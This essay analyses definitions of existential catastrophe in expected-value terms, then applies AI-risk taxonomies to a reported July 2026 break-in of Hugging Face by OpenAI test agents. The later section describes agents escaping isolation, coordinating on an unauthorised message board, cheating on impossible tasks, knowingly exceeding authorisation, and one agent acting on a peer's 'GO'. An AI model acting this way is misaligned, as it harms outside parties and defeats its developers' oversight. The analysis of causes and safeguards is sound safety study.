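A different objection in the same discussion was that a small chance of something enormously valuable can dominate the average. If humanity's future will probably be worth 100, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that we settle the galaxy and it is worth 200,000, its expected value is about 300. If astronomers then discovered a physical obstacle that ruled out settlement, the expected value would fall to 100, a loss of two-thirds, although nobody's life had become any worse. The reader who raised the problem wasn't sure that he would call such an event a catastrophe. Someone replied that this is exactly the situation Bostrom has in mind, because a small chance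 of spreading through the galaxy carries much of our expected value. Both are right that the definition counts such an event as a catastrophe. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt expected value itself, and Greaves says that people who prefer another theory of decision-making can replace it with that theory's measure of how good an uncertain prospect is.

### When the last hope disappears

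Suppose humanity has some hope of escape when the regime takes power but later loses it, perhaps because the last resistance group is caught or a new surveillance system makes organising impossible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord claim that losing that hope would be a second existential catastrophe, because humanity lost most of its expected value at the takeover and then most of what remained.

Whether they did depends on how much hope there was. In each row of the table, prospects start at 100 and end at 2.

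| Chance of escape after the takeover | Prospects after the takeover | Share of value lost in the takeover | Share of the remainder lost when hope ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 11.8 | 88% | 83% |
| 40% | 41.2 | 59% | 95% |

With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the claim is false. The end of hope reduces the value of people's prospects from 2.98 to 2, a loss of only about a third, because most of the remaining value lay in ordinary life under the regime. With a threshold of a half, the end of hope is a second catastrophe only if the chance of escape was above about 2 per cent. The claim is more plausible if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth zero, all the remaining value lies in the chance of escape, so losing even a tiny chance removes all of that value.

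At the 90 per cent threshold, no case in the table contains two catastrophes. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent, only the takeover counts, and if it is 40 per cent, only the end of hope does. If it is 10 per cent, neither event counts, although together they have destroyed 98 per cent of the value of humanity's future. The number of catastrophes depends on how the loss is divided into events, so it isn't a good measure of how bad things are.

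The formula also assumes that humanity's prospects are better than extinction. Suppose the regime is so cruel that a future under it is worth −10. A takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape then leaves prospects of −8.9 and clearly counts as a catastrophe. But if we apply the formula after the takeover, the right-hand side is negative, so even an event that changes nothing counts as a catastrophe. Greaves's benchmark is what humanity would lose by going extinct, and it doesn't work when humanity would lose nothing by extinction.

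### A lock-in that nobody knows about

Expected values depend on probabilities, which usually depend on somebody's evidence, so we risk confusing a catastrophe with the news of one. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report gave the example of astronomers finding that a comet is almost certain to hit the Earth. The expected value of the future drops sharply when they find this, so the discovery itself seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. This apparently implies that we could avoid existential catastrophes by never looking for them.

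Greaves uses a case called Secret lock-in to examine the problem. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. Powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Other people organise a resistance movement and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. They might go on hoping until the end of history, or they might one day discover the truth. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and people who discovered the truth would only be learning that it had happened.

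Defining a catastrophe as an event after which people's expectations fall doesn't work. Expectations may never fall far enough if nobody discovers the lock-in, and extinction leaves nobody to have expectations. Greaves therefore wants a way to *suppose* that an event occurs and recalculate the probabilities, whether or not anyone would notice the event. She starts with evidential probabilities, which are roughly the degrees of belief a rational person would have given the available evidence. The two well-known ways to suppose something, conditioning and imaging, give opposite answers about the discovery of the lock-in.

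Conditioning and imaging both operate on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Conditioning on a proposition discards every world in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that they add up to one. Imaging on a proposition moves the probability of each world in which it is false to the most similar world in which it is true. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, repeat an example by the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced imaging in 1976. Three worlds each have a probability of one third. A proposition is true in the first two worlds and false in the third, which resembles the second more than the first. Conditioning on the proposition gives the first two worlds a probability of one half each. Imaging leaves the first world at one third and raises the second to two thirds, because all of the third world's probability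 moves to the second.

We make a similar distinction in ordinary language, which Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) illustrate in *Four Approaches to Supposition* with the assassination of President Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, since we know that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case we ask what we would believe if we learned that the supposition was true, and the standard model is conditioning. In the second we ask how things would have gone if it had been true, and the standard model is imaging.

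Greaves uses a version called counterfactual imaging, which can divide a world's probability among several others according to the chance that each would come about if the event happened. It also rules out reasoning backwards from an event to its causes. Finding evidence of a lock-in would not make the dictatorship permanent, so imaging on the discovery leaves the probability of a lock-in unchanged, even though it is natural to say "If we found evidence of a lock-in, there would probably have been a lock-in."

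Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. People living under the regime think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is locked in, in which case the future is worth 2. Otherwise they are sure to overthrow it, and the future is worth 100. The expected value of their future is therefore 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.2. The table also includes a 1 per cent chance that both the regime is locked in and compelling evidence of this comes to light. Misleading evidence is assumed to be so unlikely that its probability rounds to zero.

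| Possible world | Value | Probability beforehand | Conditioned on the discovery | Imaged on the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in, evidence found | 2 | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Lock-in, no evidence found | 2 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| No lock-in, misleading evidence found | 100 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| No lock-in, no evidence found | 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | | 90.2 | 2 | 90.2 |

Conditioning reduces the expected value from 90.2 to 2, a loss of 98 per cent, so the discovery would be an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Imaging moves 90 per cent of the probability to a world that people had considered practically impossible, in which the evidence appears but is false. This leaves the expected value at 90.2, so the discovery causes no loss.

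Anyone who found such evidence should instead conclude that their prospects are 2, and grieve. Eva and Hartmann report, without taking a side, an argument that imaging isn't a way to respond to evidence because it doesn't preserve what one already knows. That argument is no objection to Greaves's use of imaging, because she needs to know how much difference an event makes, not what people should believe when they hear about it.

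She compares the case to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that contains a small sum. A highly reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that you will be rich, but it can't change what is already inside. Evaluating the choice by conditioning favours taking one box, and evaluating it by imaging favours taking both. The dispute between the two main schools of decision theory remains unsettled, and Eva and colleagues say it comes down to which kind of supposition is relevant to a choice.

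Greaves only mildly prefers imaging. She notes that even if we called the discovery an existential catastrophe, we probably wouldn't waste resources trying to prevent it, because we couldn't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. The case for imaging is mostly that it fits our intuition that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and not a catastrophe itself.

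A further difficulty is that the result depends on how we describe the takeover. Prospects were 100 before it. If we suppose only that a dictatorship takes over, with a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, they fall to 90.2, which is nowhere near an existential catastrophe. If we suppose that a dictatorship takes over *and cannot be removed*, they fall to 2. To get the intuitive verdict in Secret lock-in, we therefore have to include the lock-in in the description of the event, even though nobody outside the inner circle could have described it that way at the time.

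Evidential probabilities also cause trouble in retrospect. Greaves imagines that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, that everyone has known this ever since, and that someone in 2023 asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The probabilities in 2023 already reflect the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them, and the formula gives a loss of zero. She calls this the problem of old catastrophes. Using the probabilities from just before the takeover seems right, but it means that an event is a catastrophe only relative to a time and a person, since the dictators and the public have different evidence.

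### Using objective chances instead

We could avoid most of these complications by using probabilities that don't depend on anyone's evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities in their report, and one of them explained in the online discussion that they did so to stop discoveries from counting as catastrophes. We then don't need imaging for the discovery, because we can compare the chances before and after it. The chance of a good future falls to almost nothing when the secretly permanent dictatorship takes over, whatever people believe, and the expected value falls from 100 to about 2. The chance doesn't change when people discover the truth. A person looking back in 2023 can also say that the chances fell in 2010.

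These chances are hard to define. They can't be the probabilities in fundamental physics, because physics may be deterministic. If it is, the actual future has had a probability of 1 since the beginning of time, and no event has ever changed the expected value of anything.

Greaves replies that higher-level theories have chances of their own. A fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads even if the way somebody flips it fully determines its path. President Kennedy was likewise describing events at a larger scale than particles when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". We might therefore define an existential catastrophe using the chances in our ordinary large-scale description of the world.

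But there are many such descriptions, including those of biology, psychology and the social sciences, and the same event can have different chances under different descriptions. Suppose a political scientist who knows all about the regime's institutions and technology gives it a 1 per cent chance of falling, but the engineer who runs its central computers has privately decided to sabotage them. Under a description that included the engineer's state of mind, the chance would be 50 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the takeover is an existential catastrophe under the political scientist's description but not under the fuller one. Greaves thinks one level of description may prove to be the right one for this purpose, or that we could accept that the verdict is relative to a level, though either idea would need more work.

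The author who defended objective probabilities in the discussion suggested instead that an objective probability might be, very roughly, an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign. A reader objected that you can't get something objective by averaging subjective opinions. The author admitted that he hadn't worked the idea out, and suggested that for this purpose people could just imagine an outside observer who is well informed but does not know everything. This is sensible in practice, but it makes the probability depend on evidence again, since somebody has to decide what the observer knows. For example, the answer changes depending on whether he knows about the engineer.

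Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because she finds the dependence on levels unhelpfully complicated. She thinks people who are more troubled by the problem of old catastrophes could reasonably choose objective chances.

### Should the loss at least be expected to last?

The expected-value formula doesn't require permanence, so a disaster that ends quickly can also count. In a case that Greaves calls Short-lived astronomical suffering, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them throughout their lives. They outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

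If the torture lowers the value of the future by 100, it is as bad as extinction on the scale used above, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula. Greaves would prefer to exclude it. She accepts that it could be just as bad, but in the disasters that people worry about, life goes worse, or doesn't go on at all, for the whole of the future. Her preferred definition therefore requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value.

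This brings back the word that caused the trouble in Example B, so we need to specify what must be permanent. In one sense, the sadist's damage is permanent too, because it will always be true that the twenty-first century was horrific and made history as a whole much worse. To exclude his case, we have to consider only the future. Greaves suggests asking, for every later date, whether a large part of the value of the future *from that date on* has been lost. In the sadist's case, the answer is no for any date after 2200.

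Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of escaping a regime, and they do escape after 80 years. If we apply this test to what actually happened, the future looks normal again after the escape, so the loss was temporary and we have the same puzzle as before. But we can instead apply it to what someone could have expected at the time of the takeover. Humanity was overwhelmingly likely to still be under the regime at any later date, however distant, so the expected loss extended over the whole future. On this reading, the condition excludes the sadist and keeps the dictatorship. It also fits Greaves's own explanation that *expected* welfare is depressed across the whole of humanity's possible future.

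It is less clear that we should want the condition. It makes the concept more informative about the dangers people think we face, but separates it from its original purpose of picking out events about as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most would find it strange to leave out the worst event in history because it was over in a century. Greaves presents the choice as a trade-off of informativeness against simplicity and breadth. One could add further conditions, such as requiring that the catastrophe result from badly managed technology, but each would exclude more cases.

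### Eucatastrophe

If one event can destroy most of the expected value of the future, another can restore it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Greaves requires the increase to be at least comparable to the expected value that was already there. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who added the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe", in its old sense of a sudden turn, to describe the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

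A successful uprising is an obvious example. If the chance of escape was 1 per cent, the uprising raises people's prospects from 2.98 to 100, a more than 30-fold increase. The regime's history is then an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. We can then say both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to prevent and that things turned out far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

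Some eucatastrophes may already have happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the origin of life was probably one, since the future of a lifeless planet has little expected value, and that the emergence of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a candidate. For the future, she mentions the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI. By the same reasoning, we may already have survived existential catastrophes. A reader of the original report suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano, which he believed had reduced humanity to about a thousand breeding pairs. Whether or not that figure is right, an eruption that made extinction very likely would have destroyed most of the expected value of the future, and our ancestors' survival would have restored it.

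Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope", and propose that people seek it as well as avoid existential risk. The two aims are often the same. Suppose the future will be worth 100 if humanity settles space and 20 if it doesn't, and that both outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is then 60. Guaranteeing settlement would raise it by 40, and ruling settlement out would lower it by 40, or two-thirds. Anything that makes settlement more likely therefore increases existential hope and reduces existential risk.

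Greaves points out that this symmetry disappears when one outcome is almost certain. If settlement already has a 99 per cent chance, expected value is 99.2. Confirming settlement raises that by only 0.8, while ruling it out lowers it by 79.2, so a catastrophe is possible but a eucatastrophe is not. The symmetry can also disappear because we don't normally describe the absence of something as an event. We would call the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not the fact that none was ever founded. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet on which life might have arisen but didn't. It is more natural to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur there than that a catastrophe went on for billions of years.

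They also suggest that some people already pursue existential hope by trying to prepare the world for whatever comes. Greaves finds the connection to hope obscure, since preparing for future dangers is a way to reduce risk. One reader of their report thought that our main influence over the long-term future would come when somebody creates AI, and that people should then cooperate on avoiding disaster instead of competing to bring about their own eucatastrophes. Someone replied that whether there is a long future at all does matter most, but that concentrating on risks might lead people to neglect the aim of reaching a good intermediate state.

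### The definition in ordinary use

The expected-value definition can be applied to a dictatorship as soon as it takes power, and it treats a 1 per cent chance of escape as slightly better than none, not as completely different. It also implies that even a small improvement in the odds of escape is valuable to people under the regime. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent increases their prospects by about a third, from 2.98 to 3.96.

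Under this definition, it is harder to say whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, because one has to specify whose probabilities count, at what time, with what threshold and according to what values. Most people also understand an existential catastrophe as irreversible, and would be puzzled to hear that humanity had gone through one and was now doing well. A reader in the online discussion thought that the definition was true but needed translating before anyone could use it. The reader preferred to talk about extinction, which is concrete, or about potential, which people with different values can all understand.

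Some of the difficulty comes from the word "value". Greaves says Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For instance, scientists often avoid explicit value judgements and might find such a definition easier to work with. Greaves isn't convinced, because people with different values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad those events would be, and she sees no reason to think either disagreement is easier to discuss. She suggests that scientists could study particular dangers, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, in descriptive terms and leave the evaluation to a separate discussion.

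Like Convergence Analysis, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term is accurate enough. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, argues instead that assumptions which began as rules of thumb have become fixed in the usual terms, and that they now draw people away from analysing expected value. In the case of the dictatorship, someone who asks only whether the regime is permanent may treat a 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of escape alike, since neither loss is certain to last, although escape is forty times as likely in the second case.

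## Who or what was the cause? The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

To prevent an existential catastrophe, people need to know what could cause it, and several groups of researchers have classified the dangers of AI by cause. Most of the disasters they classify have never happened, so it is hard to tell when a classification is wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did nowhere near existential harm, but it is a useful test because investigators have published a good deal about it.

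In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could hack into software. It ran them as agents, which work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

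METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

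METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They did not examine the models' earlier misbehaviour in training or how OpenAI investigated the incident. Their work therefore gives some independent support to the account of what the agents did, but the explanation of why OpenAI failed to stop them comes mostly from the company itself.

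### The last step and what lay behind it

In 2019, most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they want to do harm. An accident means that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. The break-in was an accident in this sense because no person intended it, even though hundreds of agents pursued the attack for days.

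Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both classes focus on the last step before the harm, which leads people to look for a culprit to punish or a fault to repair. They propose adding a structural perspective, in which people also examine how a technology changes the situation in which they act. Some historians think that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended. AI might similarly make nuclear war more likely. If it helped one state find another's hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis.

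The structural perspective also covers how people's situation affects what they do with AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

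OpenAI ran the hacking tests without many of the safeguards on its public products, and without the monitors that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. That decision resembles switching off the brake. OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, but it hardly explains the missing monitors, which can watch a model without restraining it. Competition with other companies may have contributed, as it did at Uber. But OpenAI does not say so, and METR was studying the agents, not the company's decisions, so a structural explanation of the break-in is a guess for now.

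Zwetsloot and Dafoe also say that a structural explanation is most useful when the risk would stay about the same even if any one person or organisation had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where the reason the slope became so steep may matter more than what set off the slide. The break-in doesn't seem to fit this description. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That monitoring may be better than what it had in July, but the claim suggests that one company could have prevented this break-in by acting differently. One company may not be able to prevent such break-ins in general, because OpenAI also expects many other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon, and any of those developers could make the same mistake.

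A finer division comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They distinguish four sources of risk:

- malicious use, where people deliberately do harm with AI;
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them;
- organisational risks, where a complex system and the people running it produce an accident, as at Chernobyl;
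- rogue AIs, where people cannot control the systems they have built.

They describe these causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal respectively. The scheme attributes some of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call accidents to the organisation and the rest to the AI system, and the break-in fits both categories.

One form of rogue behaviour on their list is proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a flawed measure of success to an extreme. The test score was meant to measure hacking ability, and the agents tried to get the score without showing that ability. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. There was also an organisational failure. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders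 who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Neither failure would have been enough alone. Agents that cheat do much less damage when somebody is watching and can stop them, and poor monitoring matters less when agents stay within their tasks. Grey and Segerie class misuse and misalignment as causes of harm, and accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make harm from those causes more likely or worse. In their scheme, the break-in would be a case of misalignment that the company's failures amplified. This fits the facts, but it makes the company's part sound secondary. Someone who thinks that any developer must expect misaligned models could reasonably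 call the company's failures the main cause.

### What the company expected

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, base their classification on accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The method resembles the fault trees that safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every way in which a machine could fail. It consists of five questions:

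1. Is there a unified group that is mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference.
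5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

The tree is meant for harm to a whole society, which the break-in did not cause, so applying it here only tests how well its questions work. The first question is fairly easy to answer. Critch and Russell's example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The agents in the break-in also influenced one another in ways nobody had planned, but they all belonged to OpenAI.

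The answer to the second question depends on what counts as the technology. OpenAI had not intended to release the experimental model that did most of the damage, and presumably did not expect it to have a major impact on society. If the technology is that model, the break-in is "bigger than expected", a type that also includes leaks from laboratories. If the technology is OpenAI's advanced models in general, the company certainly expected a major impact, and we have to go on to the third question.

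The classification depends on which danger OpenAI had to foresee. It was testing the models because hacking skills can be dangerous, so in one sense it expected a substantial risk. The fourth question then leads to wilful indifference, the type for creators who knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking something like profit or influence. That seems a harsh description of a test meant to decide which safeguards the models needed. If what matters is whether OpenAI expected the test itself to be dangerous, it probably did not, because it had checked the isolated environment beforehand. The break-in was then "worse than expected". However, one team had seen warning signs in May, so the answer also depends partly on whether the company counts as knowing what a few employees had noticed.

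Critch and Russell's tree has a place for every case, but only after someone has settled questions like these. They admit that covering every case isn't enough to make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case without teaching us anything. They argue that a useful classification reveals new risks or suggests what to do. Theirs does fairly well in this case, because it makes us ask who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

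### Whose intention, and what the agents knew

The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks from existing classifications. It grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in its fourth version in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies risks by which entity's decision or action causes them (human, AI or other), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after an AI system is deployed.

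The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which 1,480 gave enough information to classify. The documents attribute 42 per cent of these risks to AI systems and 37 or 38 per cent to humans (the paper gives both figures). Another 21 per cent are classed as "other", which includes interactions between humans and AI and cases where the cause is unclear. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent, and the rest are unclear. Only 13 per cent arise before deployment, while 62 per cent arise afterwards. The remaining 25 per cent span both periods or have no stated time. These figures measure what people have written about and, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, do not show which risks are most likely or most severe.

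Timing is the easiest of the three to settle for the break-in. The model mainly responsible had not been released, so the incident belongs among the 13 per cent that arise before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. The break-in supports that warning, since a model that no customer had used harmed another company.

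Entity and intent are harder to classify, and they depend on each other. In the repository, an outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Getting into Hugging Face was an expected result for the agents that planned it, but not for OpenAI. So, consistently with the definitions, one person could record the break-in as an intentional outcome of an AI system's decisions and another as an unintentional outcome of human decisions. A third could choose "other" because humans and AI both contributed. Slattery and colleagues admit that assigning risks to either humans or AI is a simplification, and they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way. Such a test would be useful because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm, now includes the scheme among its taxonomies.

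Google DeepMind's classification, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), distinguishes four areas of risk, partly by what the AI system knew. In misuse, a user tells an AI system to do something harmful that its developer does not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, it does so without realising. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between several people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

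The reports published in August contain evidence against early accounts that made the break-in sound more like a mistake. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Other agents refused to take part, and one described what was happening as clearly unethical.

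Such passages do not prove that an AI system knows things as a person does, but Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense, so for their purposes the break-in was misalignment. Carreira may also have been right, because an agent can knowingly exceed its permissions without wanting to damage anything. One agent's case was closer to a mistake, because its error was partly about who was entitled to give permission. It hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation.

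Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas by what would reduce them. They say the areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and do not cover everything. Against a misaligned system, they recommend the precautions a company would take against an untrustworthy employee, such as restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Ordinary testing is usually enough to deal with mistakes.

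| Classification | Where the break-in belongs | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | accident, possibly with structural causes | whether competition helps to explain the weak safeguards |
| Critch and Russell | "bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or wilful indifference | which technology is meant, and what OpenAI foresaw |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | rogue AIs and organisational risks | nothing, since both apply |
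| Slattery and colleagues | AI, human or other; intentional or unintentional; before deployment | whose decision and whose goal are meant |
| Shah and colleagues | misalignment | whether the agents knew that they were exceeding their tasks |

None of these classifications treats the break-in as a case of a person using AI to do harm. Most of their other disagreements come from looking at different parts of the story (the agents, the company or the pressures on the company) rather than from disputes about the facts.

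### Why "the cause" is not unique

Many things contributed to the break-in. OpenAI had trained a model in a way that reinforced cheating and then gave it tasks that nobody had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and they found ways to communicate. Nobody was monitoring their reasoning, the right people had not heard about the earlier warning signs, and more than one company's software had security flaws. If any of these things had been different, the break-in might not have happened.

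The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed this kind of situation in his 1965 article *Causes and Conditions*. Suppose experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned stove could have started a fire. But these conditions together were sufficient, and the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie therefore called a cause an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an INUS condition.

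The reinforcement of cheating fits this description. It could not have produced the break-in without the other conditions, and a break-in at Hugging Face could have happened in a different way, such as through an attack by criminals. The lack of monitoring and the impossible tasks also fit. Each of these conditions is therefore *a* cause under Mackie's analysis, but nothing in his definition makes one of them *the* cause.

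Mackie also pointed out that we ask about causes against a background that we take for granted, which he called the causal field. Changing the background changes the answer. If we take the hacking test for granted and ask why only some of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI started got involved, the cause is the impossible tasks. METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and OpenAI's figures agree. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

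We could instead take the tasks as given and compare the test with ordinary use. OpenAI found that models taking the same test could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. In that comparison, the cause is the missing safeguards. The two answers don't conflict, because they explain different things.

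In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examine how people single out one condition as the cause, both in everyday life and in court. Part of their answer is that we look for something abnormal. Oxygen is necessary for every fire, but we don't normally call it the cause. We might if the fire broke out in a laboratory that was supposed to exclude oxygen. Internet access is likewise normal for a chatbot that looks up train times, but for agents that are supposed to be isolated, it is the kind of thing an investigator would call a cause.

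What seems abnormal can depend on who is asking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant regards drought as the cause of a famine, while an international food authority blames the government for not building up reserves. Reactions to the break-in differed in a similar way. IANS advises security professionals, and its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses weaknesses in monitoring and governance, which its clients can act on. METR wants to know how to stop models from developing such behaviour. The Decoder reports that it has urged investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the root causes.

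OpenAI also has an interest in the choice. If the main cause was that models have become very capable, the whole industry has a problem, but if it was that managers missed warnings, the problem is largely OpenAI's. Its report discusses both, along with the training. Hart and Honoré thought that common sense has principles for choosing a cause and that courts should take them seriously, so they would not conclude that the choice is arbitrary. But someone who wants to assign blame and someone who wants to prevent a repetition can apply those principles and choose different conditions.

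Another of Hart and Honoré's principles is harder to apply to AI. When we trace the causes of a harm, we usually stop at a free and deliberate human act. If an arsonist burns down a house with petrol from the garage, we say that he caused the fire, not the owner who left the petrol there. But no human decided to attack Hugging Face. If an agent's decision counted like the arsonist's, we would stop at the agents. Otherwise, we would look past them to the people who trained and tested them. Hart and Honoré were writing about human beings, and their account doesn't tell us which is right. Looking past the agents seems better for deciding who should pay, since nobody can collect damages from an agent. But engineers have good reason to look closely at the agents' decisions if they want to know why only some agents refused.

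### Different causes, the same break-in

One objection to all these classifications is that they separate harms that happen in the same way. Criminals could also have used AI to break into Hugging Face, and the company would have needed much the same defences. OpenAI warns that other people may use similar capabilities deliberately. If one attack is listed under misuse and the other under misalignment, a reader might overlook that repairing the same server would protect against both. A classification by mechanism would group the two attacks together.

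In the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues classify risks by cause and also sort them into domains by effect, such as loss of privacy or misinformation. But they place cyberattacks in the domain "Malicious actors & misuse". The break-in was a cyberattack without a malicious human, so it fits better in another domain, under AI systems that pursue their own goals or under risks from several interacting agents. Only 7 per cent of the documents in the repository mention risks from interacting agents. Someone who looked for cyberattacks only under "Malicious actors & misuse" could miss the break-in.

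Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to avoid the problem by describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of using a single set of classes. The dimensions include intent, the entity involved, whether one agent or several caused the harm, and whether the AI system failed at its work or succeeded at something we do not want. He also traces the steps from a hazard to the harm. The break-in would count as unintended by humans and as the work of several agents, and it happened because the models were good at hacking. A description of the steps could then show what it has in common with a criminal attack. This is more informative than a single label, but we still have to decide whose intentions to record, and Chin admits that the choice of which factor to call the hazard is partly subjective.

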